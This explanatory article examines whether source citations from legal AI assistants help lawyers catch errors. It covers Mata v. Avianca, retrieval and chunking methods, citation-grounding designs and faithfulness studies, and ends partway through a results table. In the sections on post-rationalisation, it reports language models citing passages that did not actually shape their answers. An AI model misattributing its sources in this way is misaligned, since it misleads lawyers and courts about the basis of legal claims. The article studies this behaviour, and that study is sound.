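# Legal AI assistants that cite their sources, and whether citations help lawyers catch errors

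## Legal citations, AI assistants and the purpose of lawyer review

Legal research assistants built on language models answer a lawyer's question in ordinary prose and link each statement to the ruling or statutory article that should support it. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which have long dominated legal research in the United States, both launched such tools in late 2023. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites surveys in which generative AI use among legal professionals rose from 14% to 26% in one year and organisation-wide use reached roughly 40% in 2026.

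A source-grounded assistant answers from retrieved legal texts and links its statements to them. Working from real texts should keep the model from inventing law, and the links let a lawyer compare the answer with its sources. The links may lead lawyers to check more, because checking is faster, or less, because the answer looks as if somebody has already checked it.

### What a lawyer asserts by citing

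Lawyers support a statement about the law by citing an authority, meaning a ruling, a statute or another legal text. A typical American citation looks like this:

> *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 104 (1976)

Estelle and Gamble are the parties. The ruling begins on page 97 of volume 429 of the *United States Reports*, the official series of Supreme Court decisions, so the abbreviation "U.S." also identifies the court. Page 104 is the pincite, the exact page at which the cited material appears, and 1976 is the year of the decision. Martin (2013) explains in *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* that a citation should let the reader identify the document and the relevant part of it, find it in whatever library or database is available, and see how it bears on the argument.

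That last function depends partly on a small set of introductory words called signals. Miller (2026) illustrates them with the *Estelle* case in *Bluebook Signals Explained*, a guide to the most widely used American citation manual. If a lawyer writes that prison officers may not be deliberately indifferent to a prisoner's serious medical needs, and follows the sentence with a citation that has no signal, she is asserting that page 104 supports the sentence directly. If she writes instead that proper medical care for prisoners is important, she has to put "see" before the citation, because the Court never said so and the reader must infer it. The case and page are the same both times, but the support differs because it depends on the sentence as well as the passage. Confirming that the case exists therefore isn't enough to confirm that it supports the sentence.

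A lawyer who cites an authority also makes a claim about its current standing. Under the convention that Martin describes, a lawyer must note any later history of a case, so omitting the note implies that there is none. An authority is good law if no later ruling or statute has overruled, repealed or superseded it on the point cited. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that records how later rulings and laws have treated an authority. The main American ones are Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw. A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one of its points, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a hand-graded test of three legal AI tools. The lawyer may be citing the case for a different point.

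### Holdings, passing remarks and statutory articles

Only part of a judicial opinion makes law. The holding is the rule on which the outcome depends, and it generally binds lower courts. A remark made in passing, which lawyers call *obiter dictum*, may persuade a later judge but does not bind one. An opinion usually also recounts the facts, the losing side's arguments and the lower court's decision, sometimes in sentences that look like statements of law when quoted alone.

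In one of the answers that Magesh and colleagues graded, Westlaw's AI assistant wrongly said that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in the digital content they created or owned in the online game Second Life. The opinion does contain words to that effect, but they describe what the defendant company had announced, and the court itself took no such position.

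Legal systems differ in how much lawyers need to read judicial opinions. In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, the rulings of higher courts are a source of law, and a researcher may have to piece a rule together from decisions made over decades. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, the starting point is an article of a code or statute, and rulings mainly interpret it. A citation to an article is easier to check in one respect, because the article is usually short and has no holding to identify. The lawyer still has to find out whether the wording was in force on the relevant date and whether another article makes an exception. American lawyers also cite statutes often, and they face the same questions when they do.

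### Mata v. Avianca

Invented citations became notorious through a minor injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, whose firm's research database had only limited access to federal cases, asked ChatGPT for rulings that would extend the deadline. Six of the decisions it gave him did not exist. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca read the filing for style and signed it, but did not look up any of the authorities it cited.

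Judge P. Kevin Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) records that Schwartz searched for one of the six cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, could not find it, and cited it anyway. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Neither man withdrew the filing even after Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. Castel found that both had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the matter would have looked quite different had they admitted what they had done at that stage. On 22 June 2023 he ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000.

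UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls *Mata* the "patient zero" of the problem. By the start of June 2026, a database kept by the scholar Damien Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases reporting improper use of generative AI in court filings.

### The industry's answer

When Schwartz used ChatGPT, it had no legal database to consult. The legal research companies responded with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and a language model then writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis relied on this method when it advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues observe that the claim could be true only in the narrow sense that the links opened real documents, a standard that a tool could also meet by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. In their own trial in spring 2024,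 the three RAG tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The vendors have since updated the tools.

### Fabricated, misgrounded and missing authorities

A fabricated citation, one to an authority that does not exist, is the crudest error an assistant can make and the easiest to expose. The volume and page that ChatGPT supplied for *Varghese* lead to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court. Anyone with access to a law library or a free website could have discovered this in a minute or two.

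A misgrounded citation is a citation to a real authority that does not support the statement attached to it. Magesh and colleagues give the example of the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The correct authority is *Obergefell v. Hodges*, so an assistant that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the case about police warnings, has misgrounded a true statement. Magesh and colleagues use the term only for correct statements and count false ones separately, but the term also fits false statements, because a lawyer checking a sentence against its source has the same job in either case. The fake *Varghese* opinion also contained misgrounded citations. It cited *In re Rimstat*, a real ruling about sanctions for lawyer misconduct, for a point about bankruptcy.

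A quick check can miss a misgrounded citation. LexisNexis's assistant described a Missouri statute that made it an offence to sleep or camp on state land without authorisation, and linked to *Byrd v. State*. The link worked and the opinion does discuss the statute, but the answer left out that the Missouri Supreme Court had struck the statute down in that case. A lawyer who opened the opinion and found the statute's number in it might well have accepted the answer.

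In another answer, the same assistant said that courts judge abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" test, and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and the Shepard's citator gave it a positive symbol. But the test came from an older case described in *Reynolds*, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer could have opened the link, checked the citator and still relied on overruled law. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because finding them requires reading the source, assessing its authority and comparing it with the claim.

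An error of omission occurs when an answer leaves out a controlling authority, an exception or a fact. Williams mentions a New York judge who called neglect of controlling appellate rulings a major problem in AI-generated filings. Every citation in such a filing may be accurate, and even good links don't help a lawyer find what is missing. Williams argues that nothing in the text points to the omission, so the only way to find it is to redo the research that the tool was supposed to do.

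### When oversight is meaningful

Courts expect lawyers to catch these errors before filing, which Castel calls a "gatekeeping role". In practice, a signature is usually the evidence that a lawyer has done this. Williams points out that certifying a review shows that it took place, but not whether it was effective.

Oversight should therefore be defined in a way that can be measured. A lawyer's oversight of an AI answer is meaningful when she has the time to check it, access to the sources, the skill to judge them and the authority to reject the answer, and when she does reject wrong answers. Most of these conditions describe opportunities that a lawyer may not use. LoDuca had full authority over the *Mata* filing, which he signed, but he never looked at a case. Schwartz had limited access to sources and was working in a field he did not know. He still ran the one search that mattered and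 got the right result, but did not draw the right conclusion from it.

Researchers who study how people work with automated systems want users to accept output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which they call appropriate reliance. Williams reduces this to two rates for a given tool and task: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both rates are necessary because a lawyer who rejected every answer would catch every error but get no use from the tool. The opposite failure, accepting wrong output, is called overreliance.

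Williams distinguishes reliance in this sense, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is what matters for oversight, because a lawyer may say in a survey that she distrusts the assistant and still paste its answer into a brief when a deadline is close.

How much checking is enough depends on how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to notice them. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI cover only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at particular times. Source links are supposed to make people more likely to notice failures.

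### Counting the errors that survive review

A simple calculation shows why a more accurate tool need not lead to a more accurate brief. The check rate is the share of citations that the lawyer compares with the source. The detection rate is the share of wrong citations that she recognises as wrong when she checks them. Multiplying the two gives the share of wrong citations that she catches, and the rest stay in the document:

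**undetected wrong citations = number of citations × error rate × (1 − check rate × detection rate)**

Take a brief with 40 citations. The percentages below are an illustration and come from no study.

| Situation | Wrong citations out of 40 | Check rate | Detection rate | Wrong citations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool without links, careful review | 8 (20%) | 90% | 90% | about 1.5 |
| Tool with links, relaxed review | 2 (5%) | 30% | 70% | about 1.6 |
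| Tool with links, careful review | 2 (5%) | 90% | 90% | about 0.4 |

In the first row, the lawyer catches 81% of the eight errors (0.9 × 0.9), leaving about 1.52. In the second, she catches only 21% of the two errors (0.3 × 0.7), leaving about 1.58. The linked tool makes a quarter as many mistakes, yet the court receives a slightly worse brief. The lawyer does save some work, because she checks 12 citations instead of 36. If she had been as diligent as before, about 0.4 errors would have remained, roughly a quarter of the number left in the first row.

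A lawyer using the linked tool needs to catch only 24% of the errors to match the first row. At a detection rate of 70%, that means checking about 14 of the 40 citations. Near that level, small changes in how many citations lawyers check determine whether the links help, so the argument depends on how lawyers actually behave when they have links.

The formula is greatly simplified. It assumes that a lawyer is as likely to check a correct citation as a wrong one. A lawyer who checks the doubtful-looking cases first will catch more errors than it predicts, and one who checks only familiar cases will probably catch fewer. It uses a single detection rate, although an invented case is far easier to recognise than a misread holding, and it gives a wrong page number the same weight as a mistake that loses the case. It also assumes that lawyers will remove every error they recognise.

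The formula does not include errors of omission, because a missing authority has no citation to count. A brief could therefore get a perfect score of zero and still omit the ruling that decides the case.

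## How the assistant finds rulings and statutory articles

A source-grounded assistant searches before it writes, and many omissions start in the search. If the search misses the exception that decides a case, the language model can supply it only from what it learned in training.

A woman in Germany orders a made-to-measure wardrobe online and asks a few days later whether she may withdraw from the contract without giving a reason. Under the German Civil Code as worded in 2021, § 312g(1) gives consumers that right when they buy at a distance, and § 355 sets out the procedure. But § 312g(2) no. 1 excludes goods made to the customer's specifications, so the answer is no unless the seller has agreed otherwise. An assistant that finds the first two provisions but misses the third will incorrectly answer yes.

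### Building the collection and cutting it up

The vendor first chooses which documents the tool can search. When Magesh and colleagues tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI in 2024, it searched only the company's own practice guides, some 90,000 documents by staff lawyers, and not the general body of cases and statutes. A ruling might be missing from its answer because the collection never included it.

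Statutes need a good deal of preparation because legislatures publish changes as editing instructions. The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Verbrauchervertrags- und des Versicherungsvertragsrechts* in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), a German act on consumer contracts, replaces number 1 in § 312(2) of the Civil Code with a new number 1. Such an instruction isn't enough to answer a client's question, so the vendor has to merge each change into the code, keep the older wording for disputes that arose under it, and record when each version applied. Rulings need similar labels for the court, the date and how later courts have treated them.

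Software then cuts the texts into passages, because a search for one rule shouldn't return a 60-page opinion. The simplest method is to cut every 100 words or so. Software can also follow the text's own divisions. A German section (§) usually has subsections, which contain sentences and sometimes numbered items. The choice of level matters a great deal for the wardrobe, because Section 312g(2) excludes the right of withdrawal for 13 kinds of contract, with the exclusion in the opening words and the contracts in a numbered list. If the software cuts at the numbered items, the passage for number 1 only describes custom-made goods, and the words that make it an exception end up in another passage. If the software keeps the whole section together, the exception stays attached to the rule, but the passage also covers perishable food, hotel bookings and lottery tickets, so it matches a question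 about furniture less closely.

### Ranking by keywords

The oldest way of ranking passages counts words. Its standard form is BM25, which Stephen Robertson and colleagues developed in London in the 1990s. Each search term adds the following amount to a passage's score:

**IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))**

Here f is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage in words, and A is the average length of all passages. The settings k₁ and b are often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, measures how rare the term is in a collection of N passages, of which n contain it:

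**IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))**

Suppose a collection has 10,000 passages, of which 50 contain "withdrawal" and 2,000 contain "contract". The IDF is about 5.3 for "withdrawal" and 1.6 for "contract", so a passage of average length that contains each word once scores 6.9. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. Ten mentions of "withdrawal" count about twice as much as one, and no number of mentions can count more than 2.2 times as much as one. Long texts contain more words of every kind, so the setting b corrects for length. A single mention in a passage twice as long as the average adds only 71% of what it would add in a passage of average length.

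BM25 works well for case names, section numbers and technical terms, but badly for the question about the wardrobe. Neither "wardrobe" nor "made-to-measure" appears in § 312g. "Withdraw" matches subsection (1) once the software reduces words to their stems, and that subsection scores even higher because it is a single short sentence. Number 1 of subsection (2), when treated as a separate passage, shares almost no words with the question.

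A matching name can also lead an assistant to the wrong case. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's assistant for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. It probably retrieved the case because both names include "Luther".

### Ranking by meaning, and merging the lists

Vector search copes better with differences in wording. An embedding model, itself a neural network, converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and its training gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The software converts the question in the same way and compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d:

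**similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)**

To get the top half of the fraction, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. It then divides by the lengths of the vectors, so the result depends only on the angle between them. A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means that the texts have little in common. "Made-to-measure" can therefore come close to "tailored to personal needs" even though the two phrases share no words. The drawback is that the score largely reflects whether two texts are about the same subject. A sentence that grants a right of withdrawal and one that denies it may have almost the same vector because both are about that right.

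Many systems run both searches and merge the results. BM25 scores and vector similarities have different scales, so a common method called reciprocal rank fusion uses only the ranks. It gives a passage 1 / (60 + rank) points for each list and adds them up. A passage ranked third in both lists gets 0.0317 points, more than the 0.0307 for a passage ranked first in one list and tenth in the other. A re-ranker, a slower model that processes the question and a passage together, may then reorder the best 50 or so. It could move the exception for custom-made goods to the top, but only if one of the earlier searches had put that passage on the list.

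### Filtering by jurisdiction, date and validity

Filters select texts by their labels. The simplest filter is by jurisdiction. A search about German consumer law shouldn't return Austrian rulings, even though they are in the same language and often concern the same EU rules.

Dates cause more trouble, because a provision can be published months before it takes effect. The law firm Noerr (2026) reports in *Implementing legislation for the withdrawal button published* that the German act also added a new § 356a to the Civil Code, which obliges online traders to offer an electronic withdrawal function. The act was published on 5 February 2026, but § 356a took effect only on 19 June. A lawyer who asks in July about a sale completed by March needs the code as it stood in March, so the filter must use the date of the events, not the date of the question.

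Checking whether a passage is still good law is even harder, because citators label whole cases while the search returns passages. A red KeyCite flag may concern a single point, so a filter that removes every flagged case will also remove passages that are still good law. A filter that keeps flagged cases leaves the model to work out which points are still valid. Neither filter would have prevented the *Reynolds* answer on abortion law, because the case that described the overruled test had a clean record.

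### Why similar text can be the wrong law

A ranking by words or vectors measures how closely a passage resembles the question. Magesh and colleagues point out that legal relevance also depends on factors such as where and when a rule applies and whether its special conditions are met.

Overruled cases show the difference most clearly. In the researchers' test, LexisNexis's assistant answered that police may search a car for identity papers if the driver fails to produce them. It described a California ruling, *Arturo D.*, that had allowed such a search, and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, which overturned *Arturo D.* A court that abandons a rule generally has to describe it first, so its opinion may match a question about the old rule very closely.

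The wording of an opinion also gives little indication of the court's rank. Westlaw's assistant credited the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, with a holding about the interest on clients' trust accounts. A panel of the court's judges had held that, but a larger bench of the same court then overruled the panel. Both opinions concern the same parties, accounts and clause of the Constitution.

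In a code, the difficulty is more often that one rule is spread over several places. Article 2 of the EU directive behind the German withdrawal rules, as quoted in the online journal Medien Internet und Recht, defines goods made to the consumer's specifications, but the exception for such goods is in Article 16. Sometimes a lawyer has to look outside the legislation to find what a rule means. Under Article 10 of the Iranian Civil Code, private agreements bind the parties unless they expressly contravene the law, so a lawyer who saw only the article would conclude that an implied conflict cannot make an agreement invalid. A commentary reproduced by Karimi, Safayani and Basiri (2026), in *TUSI*, explains that it can.

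### Searching by the structure of the law

Karimi and colleagues created TUSI to test legal search and question answering in Persian. Its main part is a set of 1,999 questions that people asked lawyers online. Each question is paired with the one to three statutory articles that support the lawyer's answer, and the search has to find them among 7,261 articles from 50 Iranian statutes.

TUSI's questions share few words with the statutory articles that answer them. One person asks whether an estate agent can renew an expired property agreement that he needs for a housing loan. The lawyer's answer relies on Article 10, which mentions neither property nor loans. On the researchers' measure of shared wording, TUSI's questions and articles score 0.03, compared with 0.27 for Natural Questions, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark.

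Karimi and colleagues built a graph that links each article to the articles it mentions, to expert commentary and to related Supreme Court rulings. After a vector search, the software adds everything one link away from the results. With the best of five embedding models, this raised the share of relevant articles found in the first five results by about 8 percentage points, to 41%. With BM25, a keyword search method, it lowered that share slightly.

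Even the best version missed more than half of the relevant articles. The software adds linked texts without ranking them, so part of the gain may come from returning more material. Answers improved less than the search did. On about 500 multiple-choice questions from the Iranian bar exam, the language model Gemma 3 got 33.0% right on its own, 36.8% with ordinary retrieval and 37.7% with the graph. The difference between ordinary retrieval and the graph is four or five questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a different model, got 57.5% right on its own.

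*Verifiable Retrieval for Legal Reasoning through Structure-driven Knowledge Graph* (Siddig, Tugeev and Georges, 2026) uses the structure of 58 German federal codes in a similar way. It arranges the codes as trees, from the whole code down to lettered sub-items, and adds 22,253 links between provisions that cite one another. In the test, the software received only the facts of each of 12,037 decisions by the Federal Court of Justice and had to find the provisions the judges cited, using its five best passages.

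Long passages find more provisions simply because they contain more text. Siddig and colleagues therefore adjusted recall for length:

**score = recall × 1,000 / average passage length in words**

| Passages cut at | Score for finding the right code | Right section | Right subsection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered items | 14.23 | 3.25 | 2.27 |
| Sentences | 13.59 | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| Subsections | 7.78 | 1.93 | 1.36 |
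| Whole sections | 3.06 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Every 100 words | 4.19 | 1.10 | 0.85 |

By this measure, sentences and numbered items score roughly three times as high as 100-word chunks cut without regard to the text's structure. But the measure favors short passages, while a lawyer mainly wants the search to miss nothing. Subsections average 70.6 words, so their score of 1.36 corresponds to a recall of only about 10%. Adding the full section around each subsection raised recall to about 15%, but it also lengthened the text to 415 words per passage and lowered the score to 0.36.

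That seems worthwhile for legal research, although Siddig and colleagues treat it as a loss of efficiency. Five passages would bring in about 1,700 extra words, which current models can easily handle, and an exception like § 312g(2) no. 1 is likely to be in that added text. Following citations helped much less. For passages cut at sentences, it raised the score only from 2.28 to 2.40, even before the researchers counted the added words. In the wardrobe case, it would lead from § 312g(1) to § 355 but not to the exception, because subsection (1) doesn't mention subsection (2).

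Recall was low partly because the test included provisions on costs and appeals, which judges cite but a search based on the facts of the dispute is unlikely to find. Siddig and colleagues did not test whether better retrieval produced better answers. Their graph does not link one code to another. It also has no record of earlier wording, so it would not help with a question that depends on an amendment.

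### Commercial tools and agents

In 2024, the makers of the leading commercial tools told customers what the tools searched but little about how. LexisNexis advertised access to its entire repository of cases, codes, agency decisions and treatises, and said that every question passed through at least five "checkpoints". Thomson Reuters listed cases, statutes, regulations, headnotes (short summaries of a case's points) and KeyCite markers as sources for Westlaw's assistant. Magesh and colleagues found little technical detail about either tool. Lawyers could not readily tell how the tools ranked passages, or whether a KeyCite red flag removed a case, lowered its rank or had no effect.

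In agent-based tools, the language model writes a query, receives the results, and then either searches again, opens a full document, follows a cross-reference or writes the answer. After finding § 312g(1), an agent could open the rest of the section or search for exceptions to the right of withdrawal, which makes the wardrobe error less likely. But it may stop early if the first two results seem to settle the question. If the tool displays its queries, the lawyer can see whether it searched for exceptions.

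### What the lawyer sees when she opens the link

Suppose that the assistant retrieves only § 312g(1) and § 355, and answers:

> Yes. The customer ordered the wardrobe online, so she has a right of withdrawal (§ 312g(1)). She can exercise it within 14 days (§ 355).

Both links are real, and each provision supports the general rule stated beside it. In its guidance for online traders, Digitalzentrum Chemnitz describes the rule in much the same way, as a 14-day period in which consumers can withdraw from distance contracts.

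If the first link opens only subsection (1), the lawyer sees one sentence, under which the consumer "has a right of withdrawal in accordance with section 355". The sentence matches the answer, contains no hint of an exception, and refers only to § 355, which the assistant has already cited. Even after checking the citation carefully, she will approve a wrong answer unless she already knows the rule on custom-made goods.

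If the link opens the whole of § 312g, the list of excluded contracts begins directly below that sentence, with custom-made goods as the first item. The lawyer can then find the mistake by reading a few more lines, even if she doesn't suspect one.

Lawyers learn to read on in this way. A model exam answer from Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf about another internet order first establishes that the customer has a right of withdrawal, and labels this an interim result. It then turns to the exclusion in § 312g(2) no. 1. The assistant's answer on the wardrobe stops at the interim result. If the tool's collection included teaching materials, the search might return the interim result as a separate passage, and the assistant could cite it as further support for the wrong answer.

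Reading the whole section won't always be enough. A tenant who views a flat and then signs the lease with a commercial landlord by email has no right of withdrawal either, but that exception is in § 312(4), not § 312g.

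## How each statement is tied to a source

After the search, the language model receives the question and a handful of passages. The tool must then connect each sentence of the answer to a passage that the lawyer can open. Most of the several methods developers use rule out certain errors, but almost none prevent misgrounded citations, in which the cited source is real but doesn't support the statement.

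### Markers written with the answer

In the simplest method, the software numbers the passages, and the prompt instructs the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage that supports it. For the wardrobe question, § 312g(1) might be passage 1, § 355 passage 2 and the exclusions in § 312g(2) passage 3. The model produces "[2]" as it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next. It can therefore pick the wrong number, leave the number out, or write "[7]" when it received only five passages.

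The order of the passages can also affect which ones a model cites. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026), models answered biomedical questions using five source documents per question, and 81.8% of the citations pointed to the first two documents. The models also tended to omit citations on yes-or-no questions, such as the wardrobe question.

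### Sources matched to finished text

A tool can also look for sources after the model has written the answer. It splits the text into sentences, runs a search for each one and attaches the best match. Every link opens a real passage, because the search can only return passages from the collection. But the search ranks passages by similarity, so the best match for a false sentence may be a passage on the same subject that contradicts it.

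*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citations written during generation with citations added afterwards. The tests covered general questions, scientific papers and fact-checking, mostly with a small Llama model. Two library specialists found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations written during generation. The share of citations that were invented or lay outside the reference collection was 37% when they were added afterwards and 41% when they were written during generation. These averages include tests in which the model had no retrieved text, so they probably overstate the problem for a legal research tool.

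Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after generation for high-stakes work, and during generation where precision matters most. Their evidence for the second recommendation is hard to interpret. On the fact-checking data, citations written during generation scored 94% for correctness, which combines precision and recall, but only 27% for coverage of the expected sources. These scores appear inconsistent, because recall and coverage are defined almost identically and a combined score of 94% requires recall of at least about 89%.

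### Quotations copied by software

A lawyer can check a quotation faster than a paraphrase, provided that the quotation is exact. Language models do not copy text reliably. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on reproducing clauses from contracts in American securities filings, along with scientific text and code. The models sometimes replaced a word with a plausible alternative, and sometimes continued past the end of the passage. In a contract, replacing "shall" with "may" can turn a duty into an option. The paper proposes a method called CopyGen, which controls when the model starts copying, how far it goes and when it stops. CopyGen increased the share of exact copies by about 35% relative to the unaided models, but did not eliminate errors.

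It is safer to keep the model from writing the quotation at all. The software developer Simon Willison describes a design by Matt Yeung called Deterministic Quoting, in which software copies the quoted text straight from the source. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers developers a similar feature. Its software first splits the documents into sentences. Claude then writes its references in a standard format, and the software converts each one into the quoted text and its location. Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, guarantees that the references contain valid pointers to the documents supplied. Claude could still wrongly conclude that the customer can return her wardrobe, even with a perfect quotation of § 312g(1).

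Yeginbergen and colleagues tried a compromise in which the model wrote both the document's identifier and a quotation, and software replaced an inexact quotation with the most similar text in that document. On general-knowledge questions, this raised one model's score for finding the right passage from 13 to 62 out of 100. On the biomedical questions, that score rose only from 6 to 24, while the score for naming the right document was 49. Finding the right passage is harder than finding the right document, and this gap is a serious weakness when the document is a 60-page opinion.

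A tool can also quote its sources without writing an answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a search system for research papers that returns only exact passages, or an empty list if a document contains nothing relevant. A legal version could not misstate a holding by paraphrasing it, but it could still quote a passage that isn't the court's view, such as the company announcement in *Bragg*.

### Citations limited to retrieved passages

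Every retrieved passage has an identifier, so software can compare the identifiers in an answer with the list from the search and reject any that do not match. Software can also check identifiers while the model is writing. In one of the methods Yeginbergen and colleagues tested, a small program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quotation. At each step, it blocks any continuation that would break the format, name an unknown document or misquote the source.

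With this restriction, a link cannot lead to an invented case, but the model can still name one in the sentence itself, beside a valid link to something else. The restriction also prevents the model from linking to a controlling authority that the search missed, even if the model learned about it in training.

| Method | Errors it makes impossible | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Markers written with the answer | None | Missing markers, numbers that match no passage, links to the wrong passage |
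| Sources matched afterwards | Links to passages that do not exist | Similar passages that do not support the sentence |
| Quotations copied by software | Altered or invented quotations | Exact quotations that are off the point or out of context |
| Identifiers restricted to the search results | Links to anything the search did not return | Links to the wrong result, invented cases named in the prose |

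A tool can combine these methods, but none of them detects an omission.

### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. With the passage numbers from above, a better answer about the wardrobe might read:

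> A consumer who buys at a distance may withdraw within 14 days [1][2]. She need not give a reason [2][3]. The right does not cover goods made to her specifications.

The first sentence needs both of its citations, because passage 1 grants the right and passage 2 sets the period. Liu and colleagues would therefore count both as supporting it. Passage 2 is enough to support the second sentence, while passage 3 lists the exclusions and doesn't support it. The third sentence has no citation.

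**citation recall = 2 supported statements / 3 statements = 67%**

**citation precision = 3 supporting citations / 4 citations = 75%**

The third sentence is true, and the outcome of the case depends on it. If the model had put "[3]" one sentence later, both scores would have been 100%.

A wrong answer can also score 100% on both measures. The assistant's earlier answer about the wardrobe probably would if the grader saw only the two provisions it cited.

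Liu and colleagues applied the measures to four search engines in early 2023, using 1,450 queries and human graders. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Those products have changed a great deal since. Precision was lower where graders found the answers more helpful (r = −0.96), a finding that may have lasted better than the percentages. Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines copied closely from web pages, which made the citations accurate but the answers less relevant.

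### Did the model use the source it cites?

Neither measure shows where an answer came from. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may write that and then cite whichever passage mentions Berlin. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and influenced it. In their view, citations added after the fact are unfaithful by design, because the answer existed before the tool looked for support.

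Citations written during generation may be unfaithful too. In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else, and 12% when it came from a random document.

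In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon instead, although the article was still available.

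This happened with roughly one in seven cited sentences on two sets of Wikipedia questions, one in eleven on a third, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. The lower figures do not show that the problem has shrunk since 2024, because the models and the counting rules differ. Khan and Bhuyan also ran the questions without the added words. For passages that an answer already cited elsewhere, the raw rate of citing the altered passage was 79% to 90%. Without the alteration, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited. Choosing passages this way may also have inflated the 55% in the earlier study.

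Khan and Bhuyan then tested three models that other researchers had developed from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The test would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. The result makes sense because the reward didn't depend on the citations.

The model in these experiments might just be following instructions, as Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge. They prompted it to answer from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

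When a model writes a statement first and then searches for a source to support it, the search is unlikely to turn up an exception that refutes the statement. The model's memory may also be out of date. The order therefore matters, even though lawyers also write down rules they remember before looking for a case, and a court cares whether an authority supports a statement, not how the author found it. Some methods try to trace a finished answer to its real origins through the model's internal signals, such as its attention patterns. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes these methods as detailed but needing a lot of computing time.

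### GANDR: a fixed format and a separate critic

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that builds citation checking into legal answers. A model called the Drafter receives the question and eight passages. It must write five labelled blocks in order: conclusion, rule, explanation, application and conclusion again. The opening conclusion is a single sentence without hedging. Every claim in the explanation and application must end with the exact identifier of a retrieved passage, so a lawyer can check each claim.

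The Critic, a second copy of the same model, then audits the draft in a separate session. It receives only the question, the passages and the draft. The researchers withhold the Drafter's reasoning because a model that has just followed an argument may tend to approve it. The Critic's tools split the explanation and the application into individual claims, compare each claim with the passage it cites, and label the claim supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited.

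The Critic cannot stop an answer. A simple program with no language model checks that the five blocks are in order and that neither conclusion is empty. If the draft passes, the system releases it with the Critic's labels, however bad they are. Over 925 runs, the system released the first draft 98.6% of the time. In the other 13 runs, it used up its rewrites without producing a draft that passed, and marked the answer as failed.

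Qian and colleagues tested GANDR and five other systems on 185 items from two existing legal benchmarks, covering subjects from constitutional law to torts. All six used the same 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model and the same collection of passages. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each conclusion was right. Under the strict standard, an answer counted as correct only if its conclusion was right, it had at least one citation, and every citation matched a passage that the search had returned.

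| System | Right conclusion | Strict accuracy | Strict accuracy, ignoring formatting slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANDR | 71.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| One model, five-block format and a self-check | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| One model with improved retrieval | 60.5% | 43.2% | 60.0% |
| One model, no fixed format | 57.3% | 38.4% | 56.2% |
| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4% | 21.6% | 34.6% |
| Self-correcting agent | 51.4% | 21.6% | 38.4% |

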